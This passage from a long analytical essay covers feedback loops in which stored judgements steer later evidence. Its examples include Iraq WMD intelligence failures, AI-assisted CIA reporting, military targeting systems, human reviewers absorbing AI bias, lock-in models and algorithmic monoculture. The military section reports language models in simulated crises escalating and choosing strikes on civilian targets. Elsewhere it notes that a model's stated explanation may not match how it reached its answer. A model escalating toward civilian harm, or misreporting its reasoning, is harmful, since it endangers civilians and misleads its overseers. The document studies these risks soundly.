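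They compared this with other kinds of memory on three sets of tasks and three models, and it had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations. With Llama 4 Scout on simulated household tasks, for example, it succeeded 54.7% of the time, compared with 41.6% for an agent that kept only records and 33.3% for one that kept both records and rules. Part of the gain may come from its method of choosing when to write guidance, which the other agents lacked. Bad guidance can still influence later tasks through the records, so an operator who discovers a faulty rule should find the tasks that used it and remove or correct their records too.

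## Guarding intelligence analysis and collection against self-confirmation

Intelligence agencies store their conclusions and consult them later, as AI agents do with the notes they save for themselves. Those conclusions also influence where an agency points its satellites and what it asks its informants, so a mistaken belief can determine which evidence the agency collects next. The best-documented examples come from the years before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

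Information usually goes round in five steps:

1. **Collection:** satellites photograph sites, listening stations intercept messages, and officers question informants.
2. **Selection:** people or software choose which of the resulting reports reach each analyst, because nobody can read them all.
3. **Analysis:** the analyst weighs the reports and forms a judgement.
4. **Advice:** the agency passes the judgement to a minister or commander.
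5. **Tasking:** the agency turns follow-up questions from officials and analysts into new collection orders.

### A fast loop and a slow loop

*The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* (Stray, 2023) describes two feedback loops in this process. The fast one runs between selecting reports and analysing them. The Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, a research body that works with American intelligence agencies, has asked researchers to automate a daily briefing tailored to each intelligence worker. Such a system has to recommend reports that the analyst never searched for. If it learns from clicks, as many recommender systems do, an analyst who suspects a country of building missiles will open reports about missiles and receive more of them, which may strengthen the suspicion. Clicks can also move a report up colleagues' lists, so a whole team may come to focus on one topic.

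The slow loop works through tasking. Analysts who believe the missile programme exists ask for more information about it, which leaves the agency fewer resources for other subjects. Stray thinks this loop may matter more, because it changes what information exists in the agency's files. Even a neutral recommender would produce a slanted selection if most of the files were about missiles.

Two common remedies for recommender systems may not work well here. One is to have software mix different kinds of reports, but it usually measures difference by content, and ten reports on ten subjects may all rest on the same assumption. The other is to let analysts adjust their recommendations, but this depends on analysts noticing the bias, and people are usually unaware of their own. Stray suggests a more promising control, a button or query specifically for finding evidence against the current view.

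The argument is based on history and on studies of commercial recommender systems, many of them simulations. It includes no measurements from an intelligence agency. Experiments with real users of video sites have since found weaker effects than the simulations did. The slow loop has better historical support.

### Counting trucks in Iraq

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had restarted production of chemical weapons. The 2005 *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry into the failure, traces this mistake mainly to satellite images of tanker trucks at ammunition depots. Iraq had used the same type of truck to move chemical weapons in the 1980s, and from March 2002 analysts saw what looked like a growing number of shipments.

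The United States also more than doubled its collection of images on suspected Iraqi weapons programmes in 2001 and 2002, after officials recommended giving them more attention, and expanded it again over Baghdad and suspect sites in March 2002. If a truck appears in one image in ten, 40 images would show four trucks and 100 would show ten, even if nothing at the depots had changed.

An analyst could have avoided the error by dividing the number of sightings by the number of images, but not all analysts knew that collection had changed. Some sites also had no earlier pictures for comparison. The barracks at Al Musayyib, which was central to the analysts' case, had received little regular coverage before March 2002. After the war, the agency responsible for satellite imagery reassessed the activity there as ordinary maintenance and supply work.

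The WMD Commission says only that the extra images may have caused part of the apparent increase. It also found that analysts had built one inference on another. They took the trucks as a sign of chemical weapons, the number of trucks as a sign that Iraqi forces already had such weapons, and those existing weapons as a sign of new production. If each inference had an 80% chance of being right, given the one before, the chance that all three were right would have been about 51%. The final estimate did not convey this uncertainty.

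Paul Pillar, then a senior CIA analyst, described a broader version of the slow loop, which Stray quotes. He compares possible threats to a field of rocks, with too few people to look under them all. If policymakers keep asking about the same few rocks, the agency concentrates on those, and the volume of its reports on them makes the threat there seem larger than it is.

The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had altered the assessments. In *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, the transcript of a 2006 Council on Foreign Relations discussion, Pillar replied that investigators had in effect asked analysts whether anyone had twisted their arms. Pillar thought the influence was subtler and worked partly through the choice of what to investigate, but said the basic judgement on Iraqi weapons would probably have been much the same without it, with differences in emphasis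 and caveats. The slow loop therefore explains the agencies' excessive confidence better than it explains their original suspicion, which Iraq's past use of chemical weapons had made reasonable.

More collection could not easily correct that suspicion, because analysts had stopped counting contrary evidence against it. Iraq had bought aluminium tubes that most American agencies thought were for enriching uranium. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, which was almost certainly true, analysts called this a cover story. This is the fast loop without any software, because the analysts' belief determined how they read the evidence, and their reading strengthened the belief.

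### One forgery, many reports

Circular reporting occurs when one source's claim arrives through several channels and so seems to have independent confirmation. It becomes a full feedback loop when an agency receives its own report back through another organisation.

Between October 2001 and March 2002, the CIA issued three reports about an alleged deal for Iraq to buy uranium from Niger, all based on information from one foreign intelligence service. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency published its own report about a week after the CIA's second. The Los Angeles Times' *Niger Uranium Rumors Wouldn't Die* concluded that these and other seemingly independent reports were based on forged documents that a former Italian spy was trying to sell. An American official told the newspaper that it was "the same bad information coming in different doors".

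Some analysts had found the story more convincing because it fitted earlier intelligence about an Iraqi ambassador's trip to Niger. French intelligence noticed that the CIA's detailed questions about the sale repeated details from documents that the Italian had offered to France and that French technicians had judged fake.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, received copies of the documents in February 2003. One letter, dated 2000, cited Niger's constitution of 1965. An agency official searched the web for this detail and found a newspaper article showing that Niger had adopted a new constitution in 1999. The article was an independent signal that anyone with the documents could have found, including the American agencies that had obtained copies four months earlier.

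Accounts differ on how much of this the analysts should have noticed. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Niger Conclusions* found that until the documents reached American agencies in October 2002, it was reasonable to suspect that Iraq was seeking African uranium. British officials said they had more than one source and had not seen the forgeries until March 2003, and a parliamentary inquiry called their analysis credible. According to the Los Angeles Times, Britain refused to give the CIA the underlying intelligence, so the CIA could not check whether the British sources were independent.

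Corrections also failed to reach everyone who had read the original claims. The WMD Commission describes how a known fabricator's information still entered the October 2002 estimate because no uniform rule required agencies to recall discredited reports. In another case, the CIA began recalling a defector's reports in March 2003 and did not finish until February 2004.

Bad evidence on one subject can also affect the analysis of another. An informant code-named Curveball invented a story about mobile laboratories for biological weapons. Some chemical weapons analysts believed the story, which made them more confident in their conclusions about chemical weapons. A review that traced only the chemical weapons reports would have missed this link.

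### What generative AI changes

Software was helping to select intelligence before agencies adopted language models. Fortune (2024) quotes Linda Weissgold, a former head of analysis at the CIA, on a system that alerted off-duty analysts to come in and look at potentially important developments. The system could not describe what had happened.

A language model can influence an analyst before any report arrives, because the analyst may ask it how to frame a question or which explanations to consider. If it offers three explanations and leaves out the correct one, selecting reports better may not help. A model may also favour the most common interpretation in its sources, and write it up so fluently that a tired analyst accepts it. If junior analysts show their first drafts to a model instead of a senior colleague, the agency loses some of the disagreement that might have exposed a mistake.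 These effects are plausible, but public evidence does not show how often they occur inside an agency.

The CIA has started using AI to write as well as to select. Deputy Director Michael Ellis said in a speech on April 9, 2026, that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. Ellis said that future AI "coworkers" would not think for analysts but would help draft key judgements and compare drafts with the agency's standards. If one model did both, its check would be a poor safeguard because it could miss errors it had introduced.

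Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says that no human was involved, but Defense One's account of the speech does not establish this or identify the report's subject, sources or readers. The announcement is therefore evidence that the CIA can produce such reports, but not that one has influenced later collection or been reused as a source. CIA director Ratcliffe later described widespread use of AI at the agency and said that people would still decide which path to follow (*Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026).

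AI might also make self-confirmation easier to detect. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, an essay by practitioners building an intelligence team around AI, proposes recording each judgement as structured data when an analyst makes it. The record includes the sources, the weight given to each, and the step at which the software found them. Nobody may revise the record, so the agency can later compare the original judgement with what happened.

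The essay suggests using the Brier score. For a single yes-or-no forecast, this is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A lower average score is better. If a forecast fails, the record can help the analyst find which source or assumption misled them.

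The Cipher Brief says that this makes analytic accuracy measurable for the first time. Philip Tetlock's forecasting projects, which it mentions, had already scored individual forecasts, so the main advance is scoring them continuously and on a large scale. The practitioners acknowledge that they have not yet shown that the method works over a long period. They also leave the judgements to people, because a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

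Scoring forecasts works only if the agency's own actions don't affect the outcome. Suppose an analyst gives an 80% chance that truck sightings at a depot will rise within six months. The agency then takes twice as many images of the depot, so sightings double and the forecast gets an excellent score of 0.04. The agency should instead score the number of trucks per image, or an outcome that someone else records. A warning that prevents an attack will also look wrong, as with hospital alerts.

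The proposed system also lets customers query the latest judgements at any time, and their queries help set the analysts' priorities. This could make analysis more useful, but it could also speed up the process Pillar described, in which officials' questions determine where the agency looks. An agency that adopts this approach should record how much of its work comes from customers' questions and how much from its own search for threats.

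### Military decision support

Military software can complete a similar loop much faster. Doctrine often describes a commander's work as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stop Saying "AI"* that decision-support systems combine sensor data in the first two stages and can rank possible actions in the third. For example, Palantir's MetaConstellation draws on satellites, radar and social media posts. Palantir says it can alert users when the data match a rule they set.

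An alert can lead a commander to send a drone, whose footage then enters the system that raised the alert. Suppose something suspicious-looking happens at an ordinary building once every 100 hours on average. Five hours of observation would have about a 5% chance of recording it, and 100 hours about a 63% chance. A system that counts suspicious events without dividing by the hours watched will therefore tend to confirm its own recommendations. A strike can also seem to confirm a recommendation if staff record the building as a military site because the software had recommended it.

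Public sources document the use of such systems much better than they document this loop. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that an American unit of 20 people using the Maven Smart System identified targets about as well as a cell of more than 2,000 people did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the recent war against Iran, the American military reportedly used Maven to give commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. Israel has used systems called Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets in Gaza. These reports don't show whether a recommendation changed later surveillance and, through it, the next recommendation. Wood and colleagues warn that secrecy makes some educated guesswork unavoidable.

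*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) provides indirect evidence from 90 simulated crises in which language models chose military actions over several turns. The average score for the expected civilian harm of their choices rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. The three models differed widely, with Gemini 2.5 choosing 0.9 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and LLaMA 3.1 choosing 3.5.

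The rise is consistent with a loop in which earlier violence makes later violence seem more acceptable, but the models may have been responding to a worsening crisis. A researcher could separate these explanations by giving a fresh model the same late-stage situation without the record of earlier decisions. The models were general-purpose, and newer ones have since replaced them. Drinkall does not claim to predict how a system adapted for military use would behave.

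*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a wargame about a US-China crisis. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) reports that the two groups differed in strategic tendencies and in views of how much aggression was appropriate. It also cites a study in which models tended to escalate crises. A commander therefore cannot assume that a model's suggestions match what experienced officers would propose.

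Officers may be able to resist bad advice. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 West Point cadets a target-identification task, followed by advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The experiment cannot show that training caused the difference, and it tested a single decision without any surveillance that might follow from it. Kahn and colleagues say there is limited evidence on how armed forces work with AI in practice.

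### Four checks on a hypothetical report

Suppose an agency is about to circulate a report concluding that a foreign pump factory has begun making missile engines. The draft has 60 sentences and cites 12 intelligence reports. Software selected those reports, and a language model wrote part of the text. The agency makes four checks before the report can influence new collection orders.

The drafting software marks machine-written passages and saves the prompts. It shows that the model wrote 25 of the 60 sentences, including one of the three main judgements. The first prompt, "What suggests that this factory makes missile engines?", steered the model towards one answer, so the analyst asks again for every plausible explanation, and in future will list some before opening the assistant. The marks also help the agency keep machine-written passages out of the documents that its assistant searches.

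Automatic marking takes little time, while marking by hand might take an hour for each report. But automatic marking misses influence that leaves no text in the draft. An analyst may adopt the model's framing of the problem and then write every sentence personally, and the draft would carry no marks.

**Analysts should trace each report to its origin.** Seven of the draft's 12 reports lead back to one defector, although three of those seven came through allied services. Four use the same satellite images, and one contains customs records. The 12 reports therefore have only three origins. The agency stores these links so that, if it later discredits the defector, it can find every judgement that relied on the defector's story, including those on other subjects.

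This might take an analyst two days. It can fail when an allied service refuses to name its source, as Britain did over Niger. The analyst should label such a report "origin unknown" and not count it as separate confirmation. If asked, the ally may sometimes be able to say whether its source could be the same defector without revealing a name.

**Intelligence agencies should reserve some collection for evidence against the leading hypothesis.** Analysts can decide what to look for by using a method called analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. They compare each piece of evidence with every plausible explanation and concentrate on evidence that could disprove one. Heuer warned that rejecting an explanation just because nobody has proved it leads analysts to stop looking for evidence in its favour.

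| Evidence | If the factory makes missile engines | If it makes only pumps | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks leave at night | Expected | Expected, because it has a night shift | Almost none |
| It buys high-grade steel | Expected | Possible | Low |
| An engine test stand is nearby | Expected | Very unlikely | High |
| Pump deliveries account for all its steel | Unlikely | Expected | High |

The agency had planned to take 100 images of the suspect factory in the next month. It takes 70, and uses 20 of the other 30 to photograph ordinary pump factories and ten to look for a test stand. Trucks appear at night in 14 of the 70 images of the suspect factory and four of the 20 images of ordinary ones, or 20% of each. The images show no test stand. The agency lowers its confidence and asks for records of pump deliveries instead of more pictures of trucks.

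The drawback is a greater chance of missing something at the factory. If an important activity were visible in 2% of images, the chance of catching it at least once would fall from 87% to 76%. The comparison is also imprecise, because four sightings in 20 images are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

The main weakness is that analysts can explain away whatever they find, as they did with Iraq. If the images show no test stand, for example, analysts might conclude that the country has hidden it. Before the images arrive, the analyst should therefore write down which results would lower the agency's confidence, and by how much. An unsuccessful search deserves little weight if the images could easily have missed a test stand.

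**People should rate a sample of outputs.** Stray recommends a scale such as the IC Rating Scale, which scores reports against the US intelligence community's analytic standards. Those standards require analysts to consider contrary information and alternative explanations. The first pump-factory draft might score high on clarity but low on alternatives, because it never mentioned ordinary pump production. If many machine-assisted reports have the same weakness, the agency should change the software or its instructions.

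Suppose the agency produces 400 such reports a quarter and picks 50 at random to rate. If two people each spend two hours on every sampled report, the ratings take 200 hours. The sample can show whether average quality is falling, but it will miss most individual errors. Stray notes that a model could learn to predict the ratings and rank new reports by its predictions, as social media platforms do with survey answers. Any blind spots the raters have would then influence what every analyst reads.

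The main weakness of human ratings is that they can make a system about as unbiased as a careful analyst but no better. A report can meet every standard the raters apply and still be wrong. Raters who see only finished reports also cannot judge what the software left out. Each month, the agency could give them 20 randomly chosen incoming intelligence reports that the software had ranked low, mixed with 20 that it had ranked high. If the raters find nearly as much useful evidence in the low-ranked reports as in the high-ranked ones, or find most of the contrary evidence there, the software is probably filtering out material that analysts need.

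## Keeping human judgement independent of the system's advice

Human review is the most common safeguard for automated decisions. An intelligence agency uses it, for example, when it has people rate its reports. Review works only if the reviewer's judgement is independent of the system's, and reviewers can lose that independence in two ways. They may adopt the system's answer to the case at hand, or they may gradually learn from many earlier answers to judge as the system does. The second can happen even to reviewers who decide each case before they see the system's advice on it.

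### What an independent reviewer adds

Suppose software classifies 1,000 insurance claims as genuine or fraudulent and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer working alone would get 200 wrong, and the two make their mistakes independently. The reviewer will disagree with 80 of the software's errors and 180 of its correct answers, so the software is right in 69% of the disagreements. If the reviewer's answer is always final, the error rate is 20%, twice the software's. If an investigator instead re-examines the 260 disputed claims and settles them correctly, the only remaining errors are the 20 claims that both got wrong.

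A reviewer who is less accurate than the software can still be very useful for finding claims that need a closer look. But if the reviewer starts making the same mistakes as the software and disputes only 40 of its 100 errors, 60 wrong answers get through instead of 20. The insurer would see fewer disagreements and might conclude that the software or the reviewer had improved.

### How people learned a network's bias

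*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) measured this kind of learning in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main task, people saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether they were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad.

Fifty people first did the task alone and showed a slight bias towards "more sad". The researchers trained a neural network on their 5,000 answers. Fifty new people then judged 300 sets each. For every set, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change their mind. In a parallel chain, the advice came from people who had studied the first group's answers instead of from the network. The table gives the share of sets judged "more sad", counting only the answers the new people gave before seeing advice on that set.

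| Stage | Chain with AI | Chain of people only |
|---|---|---|
| First group, working alone | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Network or people who learned from the first group | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| New group, before receiving advice | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| New group, average while receiving advice | 56.3% | 51.5% |

In the chain with AI, the new group's figure rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last, but it did not rise significantly in the chain of people.

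The network exaggerated the bias because the first group's answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with 3% switched to "more sad", it reproduced a bias of 3 points. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of them "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time. A network that can't tell the sets apart gets most of its training examples right by always choosing the more common label. An operator can look for this effect by comparing how often each answer appears in the training labels and in the model's output for similar cases.

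The biased network was nevertheless slightly more accurate than the people who trained it, at 66% compared with 63%. Those figures and the size of the bias imply that it classified about 81% of the sad sets correctly but only 51% of the happy ones. The people got about 66% and 60% right. Someone who switched to the network's answers would have made fewer mistakes overall but more about happy faces.

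People also gave more weight to advice they believed came from AI. They changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the network, but in only 11% of disagreements with another person. When the researchers labelled the network's answers as a person's, people changed their answer in 17% of disagreements, compared with 32% when people's answers were labelled as AI. The bias still grew over time in both mislabelled versions, though less than when people knew they were working with the network. Changing how an interface describes its advice might therefore slow the growth in bias, but probably would not stop it.

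The bias grew from 3.1 points in the first group to 11.4 in the last block of the new group, a factor of about 3.7. That would be the loop's gain if the network had been retrained on the new group's answers, but the researchers did not do this. They also could not say how long the learned bias lasts. When people worked alone, their bias shrank with practice. The first group judged 56.7% of sets as more sad in its first block and 51.9% afterwards.

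### Accurate advice, noisy advice and images

In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. They worked with three algorithms in turn, again giving their own estimate first. One was always correct, another overstated the percentage by about 25 points, and the third made equally large errors in both directions.

Working with the biased algorithm raised people's average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Working with the accurate one cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. In longer follow-ups with 50 people each, the biased algorithm raised the overestimate to about 5 points, and the accurate one cut the average error by about 3.6 points. The noisy algorithm made no significant difference to either measure. What people learned depended on whether the algorithm's errors consistently leaned one way, as well as on their size.

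Participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had about the same effect. Reviewers' own reports are therefore a poor test of whether the software has influenced them.

In a third experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed White men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after briefly seeing such pictures. The share choosing White men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%, while in a comparison group that saw abstract patterns it went from 28.4% to 27.3%. These participants received no advice, so even incidental exposure to a system's output can affect judgement.

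The experiments are strong evidence that AI output caused the shifts, because the comparison groups did similar tasks without it. They are weaker evidence about professional reviewers such as loan officers, who have training, a file to read and, in time, news of who repaid. The Toronto clinicians whom Colacci and colleagues surveyed often disagreed with alerts, so trained staff do not simply accept what software tells them. But the survey doesn't show whether months of alerts had changed how the clinicians judged patients.

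### A model of a society that learns from one AI

The effect on a whole population depends on how people influence one another as well as the AI. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study this with a mathematical model. Each person starts with one private, imperfect signal about an unknown number, and then repeatedly averages the beliefs of other people with the AI's output. Person *i*'s belief, *pᵢ*, changes as follows:

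*pᵢ*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *βᵢ*) × Σⱼ *Tᵢⱼ* *pⱼ*(*t*) + *βᵢ* × *a*(*t*)

Here *Tᵢⱼ* is the weight that person *i* gives to person *j*, *a* is the AI's output, and *βᵢ* is how much person *i* relies on it. The AI, which the paper calls an aggregator, learns from the same beliefs:

*a*(*t* + 1) = *ρ* × *a*(*t*) + (1 − *ρ*) × Σᵢ *αᵢ* *pᵢ*(*t*)

The training weights *αᵢ* determine how much each person's belief counts in the training data. The lower *ρ* is, the faster the system updates, because its new output depends more on what people believe now.

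Everyone eventually reaches the same belief. The learning gap is the distance between that belief and the plain average of all the original signals, which is the best estimate anyone could make from them. The AI improves learning if it makes the gap smaller than it would be without it.

In one example, the first estimates of 80 people in a majority group average 100, and those of 20 people in a minority group average 0. The best estimate is 80. If links within a group are ten times as likely as links between groups, the model without AI settles at 92.1, because people in the majority mostly hear from each other. The table shows where the model settles with an AI that trains on all 100 people equally.

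| Weight that people give to the AI | Fast updating (*ρ* = 0.1) | Slow updating (*ρ* = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% in both groups | 83.7 | 80.1 |
| 5% in the majority, 95% in the minority | 93.4 | 81.5 |

With fast updating, the same AI helps one society and harms the other. In the second row, the minority largely stops listening to its own members and instead listens to an AI that already reflects the majority's conversation.

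The main theorem generalises this. Acemoglu and colleagues look for training weights that shrink the learning gap at every level of segregation within a range and for every combination of reliance. A range of such weights exists when *ρ* is above a threshold, but not when it is below. Their proof shows that no range of such weights exists when half or more of each new output comes from current beliefs.

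Slow updating works better because the AI's first output averages the original signals, before people have influenced one another. If the AI then changes slowly, its output stays close to that average while people's beliefs move towards it. As *ρ* approaches 1, the final belief approaches the average of the original signals, weighted by the training weights. Fast updating replaces those signals with beliefs that the network and the AI have already shaped.

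Under the theorem, a fast AI can still be harmless. The paper proves that for any single society whose structure and reliance on the AI are known, some range of training weights helps or at least does no damage, but developers rarely know either. Giving the minority extra weight is not a safe correction, because when both groups rely on the AI equally and not too heavily, it improves learning at moderate levels of segregation but worsens it at low and high levels.

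### Why local aggregators do better, and what the model leaves out

The paper also considers two groups that each have first-hand knowledge of a different topic, such as local health services and local industry. If one AI uses the same training weights for both topics, the first group has the same share of influence, *x*, on each. If the informed group's average belief is 1 and the other group's starting belief is 0, the learning gap is 1 − *x* on the first topic and *x* on the second. The two gaps add up to 1, so changing the weights to narrow one gap widens the other by the same amount.

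A local aggregator trains only on the group that knows its topic. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that two such aggregators make both gaps smaller than they would be without AI and bring their sum below 1. A single AI must therefore do worse on at least one topic. In a company, one aggregator would learn about contracts from the lawyers' records, and the other would learn about machinery from the engineers' records. A single system could, in principle, gain the same advantage if it weighted its sources separately for each topic. Both approaches require someone to know which group is informed about each topic.

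These results rest on several assumptions:

- No outside evidence arrives after the first signals, and the true value never changes.
- All the original signals are unbiased and equally informative.
- People average what they hear with fixed weights, and never allow for the fact that the AI is repeating their own views.
- For the theorem on speed, the range of societies includes very segregated ones. With a majority four times the size of the minority, links within groups must be more than 80 times as likely as links between them at the top of the range. The paper describes this as sufficient for the proof but not necessary.
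- For the results on local aggregators, each group relies on its own topic's aggregator more than the other group does.

The first assumption, that the true value stays fixed, favours slow updating, because an AI that kept repeating old signals would be out of date if the value changed. A human reviewer also differs from the people in the model, because each new case brings new evidence.

New evidence may not be enough, however. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model people who make a fresh measurement in every round. Lock-in is a state in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. Each person treats the AI's belief as independent evidence, although it already includes that person's own. This is the same mistake as counting copies of a report as confirmation. With *N* − 1 people and one AI, each trip round the loop multiplies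 the double-counted confidence by

(*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂

where *λ*₁ is the AI's trust in each person and *λ*₂ is each person's trust in the AI. If the product is at most 1, beliefs converge to the truth. Above 1, the false confidence grows exponentially while real evidence arrives at a steady rate, so new measurements soon stop mattering. With 100 people, the threshold is passed once both trust levels exceed 0.1. The theorem doesn't say how wrong the final belief will be, and accurate early measurements could leave it close to the truth. Qiu and colleagues also note that people may trust each voice less as a group grows, which would keep the product down, and that fact-checking works against lock-in.

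### Is human output actually narrowing?

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* simulates 100 language-model agents that repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised their own views. On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, so the simulation is weak evidence about people.

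The same paper analyses about 838,000 real conversations from a public site that gave access to ChatGPT. It mainly measures the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Over a year, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. After each of three model updates, the trend turned downwards, as the lock-in hypothesis predicts. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

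This is a correlation in time. Users may have moved certain tasks from one model to another, and Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred. Chatbot messages are also an imperfect record of what people think. Someone who learns which requests work well may send a narrower range of them without changing any of their opinions.

Experiments can separate the effect of the tool from the effect of who uses it. Qiu and colleagues cite several earlier papers on the loss of variety across groups, including a 2024 paper by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski on how language models make people's creative ideas more alike. As with music recommendations, variety can rise for each person while it falls across the group, so studies of AI-assisted writing need to compare texts by different people.

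*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is the largest study of narrowing in science, and it is observational. It examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and identified about 311,000 that used AI. It used embeddings of titles and abstracts to measure the range of subjects in samples of papers. The range was 4.63% narrower for AI papers than for the others, and papers citing the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not.

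The result doesn't show that AI made science narrower, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish causation. Scientists choose AI for problems with plenty of data, and those problems might have been closely related anyway. AI papers may also add to other research rather than replace it. An AI paper and the papers citing it together covered slightly more ground than a non-AI paper and the papers citing it. Most of the period studied also predates language models.

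AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, provides a counterexample. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) compared proteins whose structures were unknown before AlphaFold's release with proteins whose structures were known. Basic research on the first group rose by 15% to 40% relative to the second, shifting attention towards less-studied proteins, but they found no such shift in early drug development. This is compatible with Hao and colleagues' study if, as they suspect, the availability of data influences what scientists research. Scientists would then move towards well-studied subjects when AI needs existing data, and could move away from them when it supplies missing data.

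### Choosing a working arrangement

The insurer from the earlier example has four main ways to protect its reviewers' independence.

**Reviewers can judge each claim before they see the software's advice.** The advice on that claim then can't influence their first answer, which the insurer should store so that nobody can overwrite it. Judging first helps measure a reviewer's independence but doesn't guarantee it. In both of Glickman and Sharot's judgement tasks, people answered before seeing the advice, and their first answers still drifted.

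**A second person can review the claim blind,** seeing neither the software's answer nor the first reviewer's. The same experiments suggest that a blind reviewer who uses the software for the rest of the week may be less independent, since the participants also answered first. The insurer should therefore choose second reviewers who do not normally use the software. A second review doubles the labour on each claim, so it suits a random sample and the most serious decisions. The experiments did not test whether a few weeks away from the software would restore a reviewer's independence.

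**The software can withhold its advice in a random share of claims.** Comparing those claims with the rest shows how much the advice changes decisions on the claims where it appears. The comparison misses what reviewers gradually learn from the advice, because the same reviewers handle both sets and carry their habits from one to the other. To measure that learning, the insurer would have to assign some reviewers at random to work without advice for several months, then give all reviewers the same test claims with known answers. Detecting a shift from 50% to 56% in how often reviewers choose "fraudulent" takes about 1,100 judgements from each group at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. It takes more judgements if each reviewer's tend to lean the same way.

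**The software can show several conflicting answers.** The closest evidence comes from the dots task, where people learned no significant bias from a noisy algorithm whose errors varied. But that algorithm showed only one answer at a time, and it did not make people significantly more accurate. Conflicting answers are most likely to help when they come from different evidence. Two models with the same errors would give the same wrong answer, making it look more certain.

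In some cases the reviewer should follow the software. Suppose later investigations show that, among the claims they settled, the software was wrong about 5% of car claims and reviewers about 15%. For flood claims, the software was wrong about 30% and reviewers about 20%. If nobody can investigate a disagreement further, the insurer should favour the software on car claims and the reviewer on flood claims. It should also check which direction the errors tend to go, since an overall score would have made the biased face network look better than the people it learned from.

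When reviewers agree with the software more often than they used to, the software may have improved or the reviewers may have started to copy it. The test claims can show which. If the software's accuracy on those claims has not changed but reviewers increasingly make the same mistakes it does, they have started to copy it. The insurer should then stop using their decisions as training labels, because the next version of the software would learn the current version's bias from them. Labels from investigations, or from people who have not worked with the software, would break that loop.

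## Testing whether many systems make the same mistakes

An organisation that doubts its reviewers' independence may add a second system from another supplier. Like a human reviewer, the second system is a check on the first only if it makes different errors. The same is true across industries, where people count on a different firm for a second opinion. When many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that make the same errors, this is called algorithmic monoculture.

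### Five lenders and one good applicant

Suppose five lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the same good applicant is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If they all use the same model, it is one in ten. Each lender's error rate is 10% in both cases, so auditors who checked only one lender couldn't tell which case they were in.

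Even a small overlap in the causes of errors can invalidate a figure that assumes the errors are independent. If a fault in a shared credit file causes just 1% of each lender's wrongful rejections, and always affects all five lenders at once, one good applicant in 1,000 gets no loan anywhere. Buying from different suppliers doesn't rule out such overlaps. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out that AI agents built on different base models typically still share a prompt template, a source of evidence and much of their training data.

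Systemic rejection, in which every available decision-maker rejects the same person, can sustain itself. When lenders' errors are independent, nearly every good applicant gets a loan from someone, and the repayments enter a credit file that the other lenders can see. A good applicant whom all five lenders refuse has no loan to repay, so the file never gains evidence that they were wrong.

Systems that read and write the same records can also come to make the same mistakes without sharing a model. Suppose the five lenders' models start out independent, but each recent loan application on a person's file raises the next lender's chance of wrongly rejecting that person by ten percentage points. The chance that all five wrongly reject the person is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or about one in 830. Language models are linked in a similar way, because developers train them on web text that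 includes other models' output.

### How a more accurate algorithm can make joint decisions worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that firms can make worse hires overall by adopting a more accurate shared algorithm, even when each firm gains by adopting it. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order, from the same candidates. Each firm uses either its own private ranking or an algorithm's ranking, which is identical for every firm that uses it. The second firm hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

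The result requires two conditions:

- **A preference for the first position.** When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second candidate on that list.
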